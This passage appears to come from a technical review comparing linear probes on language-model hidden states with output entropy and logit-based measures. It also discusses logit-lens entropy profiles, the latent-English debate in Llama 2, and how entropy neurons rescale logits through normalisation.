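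Entropy usually seems to fall and concept decoding to improve as models grow and as pretraining proceeds. In *REAL Sampling* (2024), average entropy on about nine million tokens of Wikipedia fell steadily as Pythia models grew. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested probes on 67 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The probes succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets with the 14-million-parameter Pythia model and on 94.0% with Qwen3-14B. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that a truth probe's error on OLMo-3 7B fell from 0.286 after 10,000 pretraining steps to 0.111 in the released base model. The model's average entropy on the training mix probably fell over the same period, as the loss did.

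But entropy can rise on particular inputs even when the average falls. *REAL Sampling* also found that the 70-million-parameter Pythia model had higher entropy than the 6.9-billion-parameter one in 90.2% of contexts, so the larger model's entropy was at least as high in the other 9.8%. Those contexts would be good ones to search for concepts that become easier to decode as entropy rises, especially if the larger model also has a lower loss there.

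## Can a model be confidently wrong while its hidden states carry the right concept?

Yes. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered YES to all 1,200 questions in a logical reasoning test, although NO was correct for half of them. A linear probe on its hidden states separated the two halves with an AUC of 0.964. However, the model's logits also separated them fairly well, so most of the information had reached the output.

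Other evidence is less direct. To demonstrate this fully, a study needs wrong answers that the model itself gave, low output entropy on those answers, and a probe that decodes the right concept from the same examples. Most studies instead compare how well a probe and an output measure distinguish right from wrong answers across a whole dataset. An AUC near 0.5 for entropy means that wrong answers have about the same entropy as right ones, whether that entropy is low or high.

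### Questions built on common misconceptions

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, compared probes with output measures on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. They gave 11 models, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, each question together with a prewritten answer. A probe then used the hidden state of the answer's last token to predict whether the answer was correct, with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.97 depending on the model.

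Cho and colleagues also tested three output measures on four models. One, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether the answer is true. The table also includes CCS, a probe trained without truth labels. Its training searches for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite scores.

| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | CCS | Supervised probe |
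|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The probe's large advantage appears only on the misconception questions. On three other datasets, covering science, common sense and fact-checking, P(True) reached an AUC of 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen2 7B, and a simple classifier based on the average hidden states of correct and incorrect answers reached 0.91 to 0.97. In the same comparison on TruthfulQA, the classifier scored 0.93 and P(True) only 0.48, below the 0.64 in the table.

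Cho and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's confidence in the misconceptions. They argue that if the model assigns a high probability to a popular error, any measure based on its output will favour that error. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show it directly, because the researchers supplied the answers. The model might not have generated the same wrong answers, or might have generated them with high entropy.

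The probe's direction affected what the model wrote, but strengthening it left most of the errors in place. Qwen2 7B Instruct answered 56% of 617 held-out questions wrongly. Pushing its hidden states towards "correct" lowered the error rate to 52%, and pushing them the other way raised it to 61%. Pushing them in random directions changed it by less than one percentage point.

### Three places where the right answer can get lost

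The logic test that Qwen3-0.6B failed comes from *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026). Each question is whether a candidate conclusion follows from a list of premises. Half the conclusions are valid, and each of the others differs from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as an added negation.

If a model must choose between YES and NO, its answer depends only on the margin, which is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO. A positive margin means YES. Comparing the margin's AUC with the probe's gives three possible diagnoses for a model that answers at chance:

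| Problem | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What would repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold is in the wrong place | High | High | Subtracting one constant from every margin |
| The output misses the concept | Near 0.5 | High | Reading the hidden states |
| The concept is absent | Low | Low | Neither |

For example, if two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4 and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2, the model answers YES to all four, but subtracting 3.5 from each margin makes every answer correct. Raising the temperature would increase the entropy without correcting any answer.

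Qwen3-0.6B mostly had this threshold problem. Its margin had an AUC of 0.887, but every margin was positive, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted one constant on 29 of the test's 30 logical structures and applied it to the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The examples moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy to about 82%, while largely preserving the ranking.

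The fitted constant was about 2.93. At that margin, YES has 95% of the probability shared by the two answers, and the entropy over them is 0.29 bits. The output therefore strongly favors YES even at the corrected threshold, where the two answers are treated as equally likely.

The probe's AUC was 0.076 higher than the margin's, so some information about validity was easier to read from the hidden states than from the output. The difference shrank to 0.010 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.008 for the 8-billion one. Small differences in AUC can still matter for a model's errors, since the 4-billion model got 82 of the 1,200 questions wrong and a probe trained on other logical structures gave the right verdict on 63.4% of them.

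In a second task, an ant moves around a grid, and the model must say whether a proposed final position is correct. On routes of four to six moves, Qwen3-0.6B had an AUC of 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe. On routes of two or three moves, these rose to 0.587 and 0.704. The longer routes therefore fit the third diagnosis, in which the concept is mostly absent, although a linear probe could miss a position that the network encodes nonlinearly. The shorter routes come closer to the second diagnosis, since the margin reflects little of the information the probe finds.

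The three diagnoses don't cover every failure. When the prompt replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 for one order of the options. The margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, so the information was in the output but attached to the wrong letters. Reversing the margin's sign would correct this, but adding a constant could not.

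### When the right answer has probability but loses

A model can also give the right answer substantial probability without choosing it. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, studied this with trivia questions. For each question, they calculated the probability of the right answer by adding up the probabilities of the first tokens of its accepted wordings.

In one example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The accepted first tokens have a total probability of 0.501, including "Saint" at 0.244, "C" at 0.131 and "St" at 0.115. But the most probable token is "Mos", at 0.312, so a model that always picks the top token starts on a wrong answer.

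Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2 at the first token. These made up 16% to 47% of the wrong answers from nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, and the share rose with model size in both families. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, wrong answers fell from 2,751 to 1,908, but commitment failures rose from 453 to 777.

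This rise also occurs in base models, so it does not require instruction tuning, though tuning does seem to increase confidence in the wrong choices. The last two columns below give the average probability of the first token, using only the commitment failures in which that token matched none of the accepted wordings.

| Model | Commitment failures, instruction-tuned | Commitment failures, base | Wrong token's probability, instruction-tuned | Wrong token's probability, base |
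|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 16% | 15% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41% | 42% | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16% | 18% | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 40% | 0.49 | 0.33 |

The rate was 2% or less in the Qwen3.5 base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. These models usually begin their output with a line break, so the first token carries little information about the answer.

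These figures measure output probability, not what a probe can read from hidden states. They also overstate how often the right answer was available. In about 80% of commitment failures, the first token matched the start of an accepted answer and the answer went wrong later. For example, a model might write "Adam Levine" when the answer is Adam Smith. The probability on "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith even if the model was going to name the singer from the start.

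The remaining 20% are better evidence, but the model is not nearly certain in these cases. If the right answer has a probability of at least 0.2 and the top token belongs to a different answer, the entropy at that token must be at least 0.72 bits.

The wrong answer is usually more probable than the right one even when the probabilities of the right answer's different wordings are combined. Yeom and colleagues grouped similar tokens among the top 50 before choosing, but this corrected only 2.4% of the first-token failures in the instruction-tuned Llama 70B and 1.8% in Qwen 72B. In these models, nearly all the right answer's probability was already on one token, and the wrong token was typically about 1.5 times as probable as all the right answer's tokens together.

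### Predicting errors with probes and with entropy

If hidden states contain information about errors that the output lacks, probes should predict errors better than entropy does. In mathematics, the size of the probes' advantage depends on when during reasoning the two are compared. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) tested two 8-billion-parameter models on 1,500 competition problems, half easy and half hard. After only four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.84. The best baseline combining entropy with length reached 0.59, after eight tokens.

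Part of the probe's success comes from detecting which problems are hard. After four tokens, its AUC was 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones. David also limited every solution to 512 tokens, and 566 were unfinished when they were cut off, so the probe may partly have predicted which solutions would reach the limit. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) includes question difficulty in the baseline. Compared with that baseline, hidden states early in the reasoning add little across questions, but they still help to distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

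Entropy is better at separating right from wrong answers once the whole solution is available. *REWIND* (2026) reports that mean token entropy did this with an AUC of 0.746 on 500 competition problems. It averaged 0.371 over wrong answers and 0.177 over right ones. For 88% of the questions that had both right and wrong answers, the wrong ones had higher mean entropy. Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, which may be why entropy is more informative here than in Gamal Eldin's averages over types of problem.

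Probes have little or no advantage in some tests on code. For DiffuCoder, a model that generates code by filling in masked tokens over several passes, *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.842 for a probe and 0.838 for token entropy. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe had an AUC of 0.677, compared with 0.703 for the log-probability of the completed code. Hidden states may still contain more information than these probes extracted, but these scores don't show it.

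In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) separate confident factual errors from uncertain ones. They asked three models questions from PopQA, a dataset of facts about entities. For each question, they generated one answer by always choosing the most likely token and five more by sampling. If all six answers are wrong, the first counts as a confident error when at least four of the samples repeat it and as an uncertain error when at most two do.

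Sadeghi and Becker then pushed the hidden states towards "unknown". This raised the share of errors where the models said they didn't know by 18 to 44 percentage points for uncertain errors, but only 2 to 5 points for confident ones. The steering also rarely produced the right answer when one of the samples had contained it. Since probes read dates and places best when a model's answers are stable, as described earlier, a good test would check whether the right answer is decodable specifically on confident errors. Some researchers partly do this by testing probes among answers with similar output confidence.

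Difficulty is another concept that probes seem to read better than entropy does. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict human ratings of mathematics problems from the last token of the question. They compared the predictions with the entropy of the first answer token:

| Model | Rank correlation with difficulty, probe | Rank correlation with difficulty, entropy | Probe, adjusted | Entropy, adjusted |
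|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.846 | 0.599 | 0.100 | 0.372 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.866 | 0.387 | 0.427 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.820 | 0.175 | 0.291 | −0.083 |

The probe's adjusted figure controls for entropy, question length and topic, and entropy's controls for the probe. After adjustment, the probe keeps about half its correlation for the DeepSeek model but very little for Qwen, where entropy keeps more. Topic and length may therefore explain much of the probe's high score, since problems in advanced subjects tend to have higher ratings. When Lee and colleagues applied the same probes to a different set of problems, the rank correlations fell to between 0.25 and 0.47.

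The two measures also differ within a solution. In examples Lee and colleagues examined, entropy was mostly close to zero when the model wrote numbers, while the difficulty score was higher. A wrong digit can spoil the rest of a calculation, so low entropy at a digit doesn't mean the step is safe.

### Grammar and sentence probability

The probability a language model assigns to a sentence depends on much more than grammar. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common mistake, but it may be more probable than a long, unusual grammatical sentence because it is short and uses ordinary wording. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, tested whether hidden states separate grammar from these other influences.

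They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged copies of them by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. A linear probe learned to distinguish the originals from the damaged copies. They then tested it on sentences that linguists and other researchers had labelled as acceptable or unacceptable, using six base models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. The baseline was the average log-probability of a sentence's tokens, which is the negative of per-token loss and not a measure of entropy. The ranges run from the lowest to the highest end of the 95% intervals for the six models:

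| Test | Sentence probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, all sentences (AUC) | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| BLiMP, matched pairs (accuracy) | 0.75–0.80 | 0.80–0.88 |
| CoLA (AUC) | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym (AUC) | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

Sentence probability does much better on matched pairs, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself", because the sentences share nearly all their words and the effects of rare words and unusual topics mostly cancel. For this type of error, sentence probability ranked 98% to 99% of pairs correctly, slightly better than the probe. Across unrelated sentences, its AUC was only 0.65 to 0.69, compared with 0.78 to 0.93 for the probe. As with the logic questions, the output contains information about the concept that a single threshold can't extract. Here, though, the best threshold varies from sentence to sentence, so subtracting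 one constant would not help.

Sentence probability did better than the probe, however, when both sentences were grammatical but one was less plausible, such as "The actor won the battle" instead of "The actor won the award". The rank correlation between the two scores was modest, from 0.09 to 0.47 depending on the model and dataset, so the probe had learned something other than how probable a sentence is. Adding sentence probability to the probe's inputs did not consistently improve its performance, probably because the hidden states already contained much of that information.

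### Does the probe learn the dataset's labels?

A supervised probe may succeed because right and wrong answers in its training data look different, even if the model has no representation of which ones are right. TruthfulQA has this problem. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, including length, hedging and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions or using a language model, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.715. Negation mattered most, and without the negation features the AUC fell to 0.592. Correct answers to questions about misconceptions often deny something, so detecting "no" and "not" helps a probe distinguish them from wrong answers.

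Cho and colleagues checked for some shortcuts. A probe that used only answer length reached 0.54, and their main probe still worked on paraphrases it had not seen. But a paraphrase usually keeps a negation, so neither check rules out that the main probe relies on negation, the most useful surface cue.

The smaller models' scores suggest that shortcuts affect probe performance. Supervised probes on GPT-2 reached an AUC of 0.80 on TruthfulQA, but the label-free CCS probe reached only 0.54. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe for GPT-2 on TruthfulQA and applied it to the three other datasets, its average AUC was 0.50. Training on several datasets at once brought no real improvement. These results would make sense if the GPT-2 probe mostly read features peculiar to TruthfulQA's answers.

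The case for a real representation of truth is stronger in the larger models. CCS reached 0.80 on Qwen2 7B and 0.85 on Mistral 7B without truth labels, although it too can pick up a prominent feature other than truth. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA still transferred poorly, with average AUCs of 0.66 and 0.39, but training on several datasets raised these to 0.91 and 0.81 on held-out datasets. A single surface cue is unlikely to work equally well on science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims.

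Good performance within one dataset is much weaker evidence. On HaluEval, a dataset of accurate and invented answers, a newly trained probe had an AUC of 0.99. But Namjoo and colleagues got 0.973 using only the six surface features, largely because the invented answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3.

The problem can be just as serious when a model writes its own answers. Villuri and colleagues had Qwen models write the conclusions of logical arguments and asked two other language models to judge them. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, predicted a strict judgement of correctness with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for probes on the hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader can recognise without a probe. The main logic test therefore allows only YES or NO answers.

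Even there, the probe's output depended partly on the conclusion alone. Its AUC was 0.962 with the premises and still 0.817 without them. For invalid conclusions that kept the same words but swapped the roles of two things, removing the premises lowered the AUC from 0.915 to 0.592, so its output there must have depended mostly on whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

Labels can also match the wrong concept. Some probes for lying learn to distinguish prompts that tell the model to be honest from prompts that tell it to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calculates how often this label agrees with whether the model actually lied. If the two prompts are equally common, and the model lies at rates d_h and d_d after the honest and deceptive instructions, the agreement is

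½[(1 − d_h) + d_d]

If the model always follows the instruction to be honest or to lie, its behavior matches the instruction in every example, and no test on those examples can show whether the probe detects the instruction or the lie. If the model lies 10% of the time when told to be honest and 60% of the time when told to lie, the match falls to 75%, and the mismatched examples can show which one the probe detects.

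*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) applies a similar idea to correctness, balancing the training labels so that the answer text alone gives no clue to the label. The grammar study avoids the problem differently. Its probe learned from randomly damaged sentences but also detected the errors in human-made tests. For TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues released a subset of 476 questions on which their surface features score only 0.528. Comparing probes and entropy again on that subset, using the models' own answers, would show how much of the probes' advantage remains without these cues.

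## Where in the network is output entropy set?

No single layer sets output entropy. Researchers can change it by altering hidden states in the middle of the network or by switching off a few neurons in the last layer. Switching off those neurons is the clearest case of entropy changing while the concept stays the same, because in some models they mainly rescale the logits. The concept is often readable many layers earlier.

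### Entropy from layer to layer

The logit lens gives a next-token distribution, and therefore an entropy, at each layer. Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026) call this series of entropies an entropy profile in *Entropy-Lens*. They interpret a rise between two layers as the model adding candidates for the next token, and a fall as the model dropping some.

To check this, they counted the candidates at each layer, defined as the smallest set of tokens whose total probability is above 0.6. If four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, there are two candidates. If each has 0.25, there are three. The rank correlation between changes in entropy and changes in the number of candidates was 0.74 and 0.83 in two Llama 3.2 models, and 0.85 and 0.88 in two Gemma 2 models. Some correlation is inevitable because both numbers summarise the same distribution, but correlations this high make it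 implausible that entropy changed mainly through the thousands of very unlikely tokens.

Ali and colleagues expressed depth as a share of total layers and found that models from the same family had similar entropy profiles at every size. In GPT models, entropy started high and gradually fell. In Llama models, it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell only near the end. The lens fits early layers poorly, so low entropy in the first layers of a Llama model probably doesn't mean that the model has already narrowed down the next token. Readings from middle layers can also mislead. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) used the lens on models that had to answer A or B, and found that the top token in the middle layers was often an ordinary word rather than A or B.

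Ali and colleagues also skipped layers while models answered multiple-choice questions. In the Llama models, skipping only the layer with the largest rise in entropy reduced accuracy to chance. In three of four Gemma 2 models, skipping the layers with the largest rises reduced accuracy more than skipping those with the largest falls. The fourth, the instruction-tuned 2-billion-parameter model, showed the opposite.

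The comparison layers were chosen at random, so they could lie at any depth. In a Llama profile the largest rise in entropy probably comes early, and removing an early layer disturbs the input to every later layer. The experiment shows that the layers with the largest rise matter, but showing that the rise is the reason would require comparing them with other layers at similar depth.

### The meaning before the word

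Entropy doesn't depend on which tokens are likely. If "flower" has a probability of 0.9 at one layer and its Chinese translation has 0.9 at the next, the entropy can be the same. Something close to this happens in Llama 2, whose training data was about 90% English.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave Llama 2 models prompts such as four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" (flower) without one. They chose answers that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so they could read the probability of each version from the logit lens. The 80-layer model went through three stages when translating into Chinese:

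| Layers | Entropy under the logit lens | More probable version of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | Neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, so its maximum entropy is about 15 bits, and its output distribution is close to uniform in the first stage. Entropy fell sharply about halfway through the network, when the right meaning became readable. It then stayed low, with a slight rebound, while probability moved from the English word to the Chinese one. If we group words into classes by meaning, the between-class entropy was at most 1–2 bits from layer 41 onward, and the last ten layers mainly determined the language.

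The first stage also shows that one can infer little about a hidden state from high lens entropy. Wendler and colleagues measured how closely the states align with the unembedding vectors, on a scale where 100% is the typical alignment of those vectors with one another. The score was about 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. Most of each state therefore lay in directions that the logit lens can't detect. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent the concept itself, in a region of the hidden space that is closer to English words than to Chinese ones.

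Even the near-uniform distribution at the start of the network may not be general, since Ali and colleagues found low entropy in the first layers of their Llama models. They used different prompts, including a blank one, and their models included later versions of Llama.

### Is the English stage an artefact of the probe?

The evidence for an English stage depends heavily on the logit lens. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compares the logit lens with two other methods on the same hidden states, using up to 12 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One, the tuned lens, first transforms the hidden state with a linear map and an offset, trained separately for each layer to predict the last layer's state. The other, the cluster method, doesn't use the vocabulary. It fits a bell-shaped cluster to the hidden states of texts in each language, then calculates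 which cluster a new state most probably belongs to.

On non-English questions, the logit lens gave much more probability to English than the tuned lens and the clusters did. Those two methods favoured the language of the question. The gap between the clusters and the logit lens was widest from halfway to three-quarters of the way through the network.

Each method has a bias that could explain its result. The tuned lens is trained to reproduce the final prediction, which is in the target language, so it could hide a real English stage, and Wendler and colleagues avoided it for that reason. The clusters come from input texts, so they may detect the language of the question even if the model is preparing an answer in another form. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which method is right, because nobody can observe a model's "latent language" independently.

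They did find a strong English competitor in Llama 2 when they repeated the translation test, and a weaker one in Aya-23 and Apertus, two more multilingual models. So there is good evidence that English words become probable under the logit lens in Llama 2. It is still unclear whether the model's intermediate computation uses English or concepts close to English. This dispute is more about language than meaning, since none of the three methods tests whether a probe could read "flower" from the same states.

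How uncertainty about language changes with depth also varies between models. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) reports that the entropy over languages rises from about layer 20 in Llama 3.1 and Mistral-Nemo, but starts high and falls towards the end in Aya-Expanse. The rise would be expected if the lens first favoured English and then showed a mixture of English and the target language. If the early preference for English is partly an artefact, the low early entropy is too.

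### Why the last layer is often not the best one to probe

Skean and colleagues used each layer's hidden states as summaries of texts in 32 tasks that involved classifying, grouping or ranking the texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Comparing the best of dozens of layers with the last one favors the intermediate layers somewhat by chance, but chance alone wouldn't put the best layer near the middle so often. The classification tasks resemble probing, while grouping texts also depends on the distances between their vectors.

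The training objective may explain the pattern. Skean and colleagues also tested five image models. One was trained to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token, and its accuracy peaked in the middle layers. The other four were trained with different objectives, and their accuracy rose up to the last layer. This result fits the idea that the last layers specialise in predicting the next item, but it isn't conclusive, because there were only five models and they also differed in other respects.

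Information about whether an answer will be correct can also peak before the final layers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's forecasts of events would prove correct. In a 36-layer model, probes on layers 19 to 24 worked best. Probes already had an AUC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

Wendler and colleagues propose that the last stage discards information that isn't needed to predict the next token, which is also consistent with the RRXOR results described earlier. If so, late layers could make a concept harder to decode while entropy stays the same or falls. A drop in decodability at the last layer therefore doesn't show that the model has become less certain of its next token.

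### Middle layers also influence entropy

The curvature experiments of King and colleagues suggest that changes in the middle of the network can alter the final entropy. If x_k is the hidden state at token k, the step to the next token is v_k = x_{k+1} − x_k. Curvature is the angle between one step and the next:

c_k = arccos( v_{k+1} · v_k / (‖v_{k+1}‖ ‖v_k‖) )

The correlation between output entropy and the average of the last three angles peaks at about 0.15, near layer 23 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. At the layers where the path is straightest, neither the length of the hidden states nor the size of the steps predicted entropy as well as this average did.

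To test causality, King and colleagues nudged the hidden state of one token in a middle layer and let the model finish its computation. Each nudge was a fifth as long as the step to the next token, and they tried 300 per token. They then checked whether the nudges that bent the path more also raised entropy more. The answer depended on the directions they allowed:

| Directions allowed for the nudge | Did more curvature go with higher entropy? |
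|---|---|
| Any direction in the hidden space | Not reliably |
| A random plane | Not reliably |
| The two directions in which hidden states vary most | Not reliably |
| The two main directions of this text's own steps | Yes |
| The plane of the two most recent steps | Yes, most strongly |

The comparison was adjusted so that all five types of nudge changed the path's curvature by similar amounts. The difference is therefore not simply that some nudges bent the path more than others.

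These results are good evidence that hidden states in the middle layers affect output entropy, but weaker evidence that curvature itself is the cause. If any bend in the path raised entropy, random nudges should have raised it too, but they didn't. Moving a hidden state along the text's own path may also change what the state represents, and that change, rather than curvature, could make the next token less predictable. The correlations also don't give the size of the effect in bits.

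In King and colleagues' training experiment, described earlier, rewarding curvature instead of penalising it raised entropy on two of three datasets. Penalising curvature at layers other than 7 and 8 of the 12-layer model consistently worsened validation loss. They didn't run probes in this experiment or after the nudges, so neither experiment shows whether entropy and decodability changed together.

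### How entropy neurons work

The last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 contains a few neurons that seem to do very little. Their output weights are large, yet they hardly favour one token over another. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explain how these entropy neurons affect the output:

1. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the hidden state, multiplied by how active the neuron is.
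2. The unembedding matrix nearly ignores some directions. In GPT-2 Small, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions, about a dozen directions have almost no effect on the logits.
3. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions, so they make the hidden state longer without directly changing the logits.
4. The final normalisation step then divides by a larger number, so the part that does affect the logits shrinks.
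5. All the logits shrink by about the same factor, and entropy rises.

For example, let u be the part of the hidden state that affects the logits and n the part that doesn't, at right angles to u. After normalisation, the useful part is proportional to

u / √(‖u‖² + ‖n‖²)

If n starts at zero and a neuron makes it √3 times as long as u, the total length doubles and every logit halves. In the earlier three-token example, this would raise entropy from 0.64 to 1.20 bits.

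To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activity at its average value and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated the measurement while preventing the normalisation step from adjusting to the new length. The loss changed by about the same amount both times for randomly chosen neurons, but by much less the second time for the entropy neurons. Most of these neurons' influence therefore passed through normalisation.

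Rescaling explains about 80% of what these neurons do in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% of what the corresponding neurons do in Pythia and Gemma.

### Why a model would lower its own confidence

Entropy neurons seem to reduce the loss from confident mistakes. Stolfo and colleagues kept the activity of one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small from rising above its average. Loss then fell slightly where the model was right and rose sharply on some tokens where it was confidently wrong. In one text, the model assigned a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", but a different token followed. The neuron became active at that point and reduced the loss.

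The same neuron is active in repeated text. When a passage of 100 tokens appears twice in a row, GPT-2 Small has much lower output entropy on the second copy. The model relies on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. Limiting the neuron's activation during the second copy further reduced entropy by up to 70%.

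The neuron that adjusts entropy is in the last layer, but the signal it responds to comes from much earlier. Disabling three induction heads about halfway through the network brought the neuron's activity nearly back to its level in the first copy.

### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that move the output toward or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in the training data. These frequencies are a sensible fallback when the context is little help in predicting the next token. In Pythia-410M, the output was closer to them when its entropy was higher, with a correlation of −0.63 between entropy and distance from the frequencies.

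A token-frequency neuron changes each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency:

new z_i = z_i + c (log f_i − average log f)

Here f_i is the frequency of token i, and c depends on the neuron's activity. Suppose the logarithms are natural and one token is ten times as common as another. The ratio of the more common token's probability to the other's is multiplied by ten if c is 1 and divided by ten if c is −1.

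Stolfo and colleagues identified these neurons by fixing a neuron's activity at its average and then restoring only the part of the logits that follows this frequency pattern. For some neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B, restoring that part removed about 60% of the effect on loss.

One neuron in Pythia-410M makes common tokens less probable, yet its activity raises entropy and brings the output closer to the token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues attribute this to the model predicting common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants, so suppressing them brings the output closer to those frequencies.

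Token-frequency neurons can change which token is most probable, since they raise some logits and lower others. They can also change the probability of a whole class if its words are unusually common or rare. A shift towards common words could favour "dog" over "axolotl" without changing the total probability of animal words, but it could also raise the total for pronouns and lower the total for names.

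### Later tests of entropy neurons

If entropy neurons act through normalisation, they should stop working without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the variable divisor in each normalisation step with a constant, fine-tuning the model after each replacement. The entropy neurons were inactive in the resulting models.

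The models without normalisation had a loss on filtered text only 0.03 to 0.1 nats above that of the best comparison model. Entropy neurons therefore seem either to make little difference to average loss or to be replaceable by other parts of the network.

On an unfiltered dataset, the modified GPT-2 XL had a median loss of 1.09 nats, close to the original's 1.01. But its average loss was 130, compared with 2.44, because the model was extremely overconfident on a very small number of sequences. Entropy neurons appear to limit this kind of error. However, the unfiltered dataset included sequences with tokens that never appeared in the fine-tuning data, so unfamiliar tokens could also explain the failures.

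Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether entropy neurons change only a model's confidence or also its answer. They gave models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model could repeat "Italy", give the answer it had learned in training or say something else. They then fixed the entropy neurons at their average activity.

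In Phi-1.5, 99.5% of the answers from training stayed in the same category, as did 99.5% of the copied answers. Among the other answers, 2.5% switched to the answer in the prompt, compared with 0.3% when the researchers fixed random neurons instead. They report similar shifts of 6.2% in Llama 3 8B, 3.3% in GPT-2 and 2% in Pythia-1.4B. The overall effect was larger than that of about 99% of random groups of neurons in Phi-1.5, Llama 3 8B and GPT-2, but larger than that of only 91% to 92.5% in Mistral 7B and Pythia-1.4B.

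Most answers therefore stay the same when entropy neurons are removed, though a few change completely. In one example, Phi-1.5 completed "Kentucky's official language is" with "English", but switched to the prompt's false claim of "Japanese" when the neurons were held fixed. Perfect rescaling could not cause this switch, because it keeps the logits in the same order. The neurons must also have some direct effect on individual tokens, which matters when two answers are nearly tied.

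Tighidet and colleagues also found that these neurons don't always have large output weights, which had helped to identify them in GPT-2. In Llama 3 8B, the neurons that write into the nearly ignored directions have smaller weights than the others.

### Which late changes leave the concept intact?

Rescaling through entropy neurons is the best candidate for changing output entropy while preserving concept representations. Before normalisation, a neuron that writes only into directions with almost no direct effect on the logits doesn't change the rest of the hidden state, so a probe that reads the rest should work as before. Normalisation then shrinks the rest by an amount that varies from token to token. This variation could slightly affect a probe with a fixed threshold, and in Ravfogel and colleagues' one-layer model, such variation made truth decodable. The studies of entropy neurons measured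 loss, entropy and answers but not probe scores, so the mechanism predicts that concepts are preserved, but these studies didn't test it.

Even perfect rescaling can change which concept the output favours. Here is what happens to one distribution when every logit halves:

| | hammer | dog | cat | wolf | All animals | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 1.66 bits |
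| After | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.92 bits |

"Hammer" remains the most probable token, but animals now have more total probability than tools. The balance between classes can therefore shift even when the top token stays the same.

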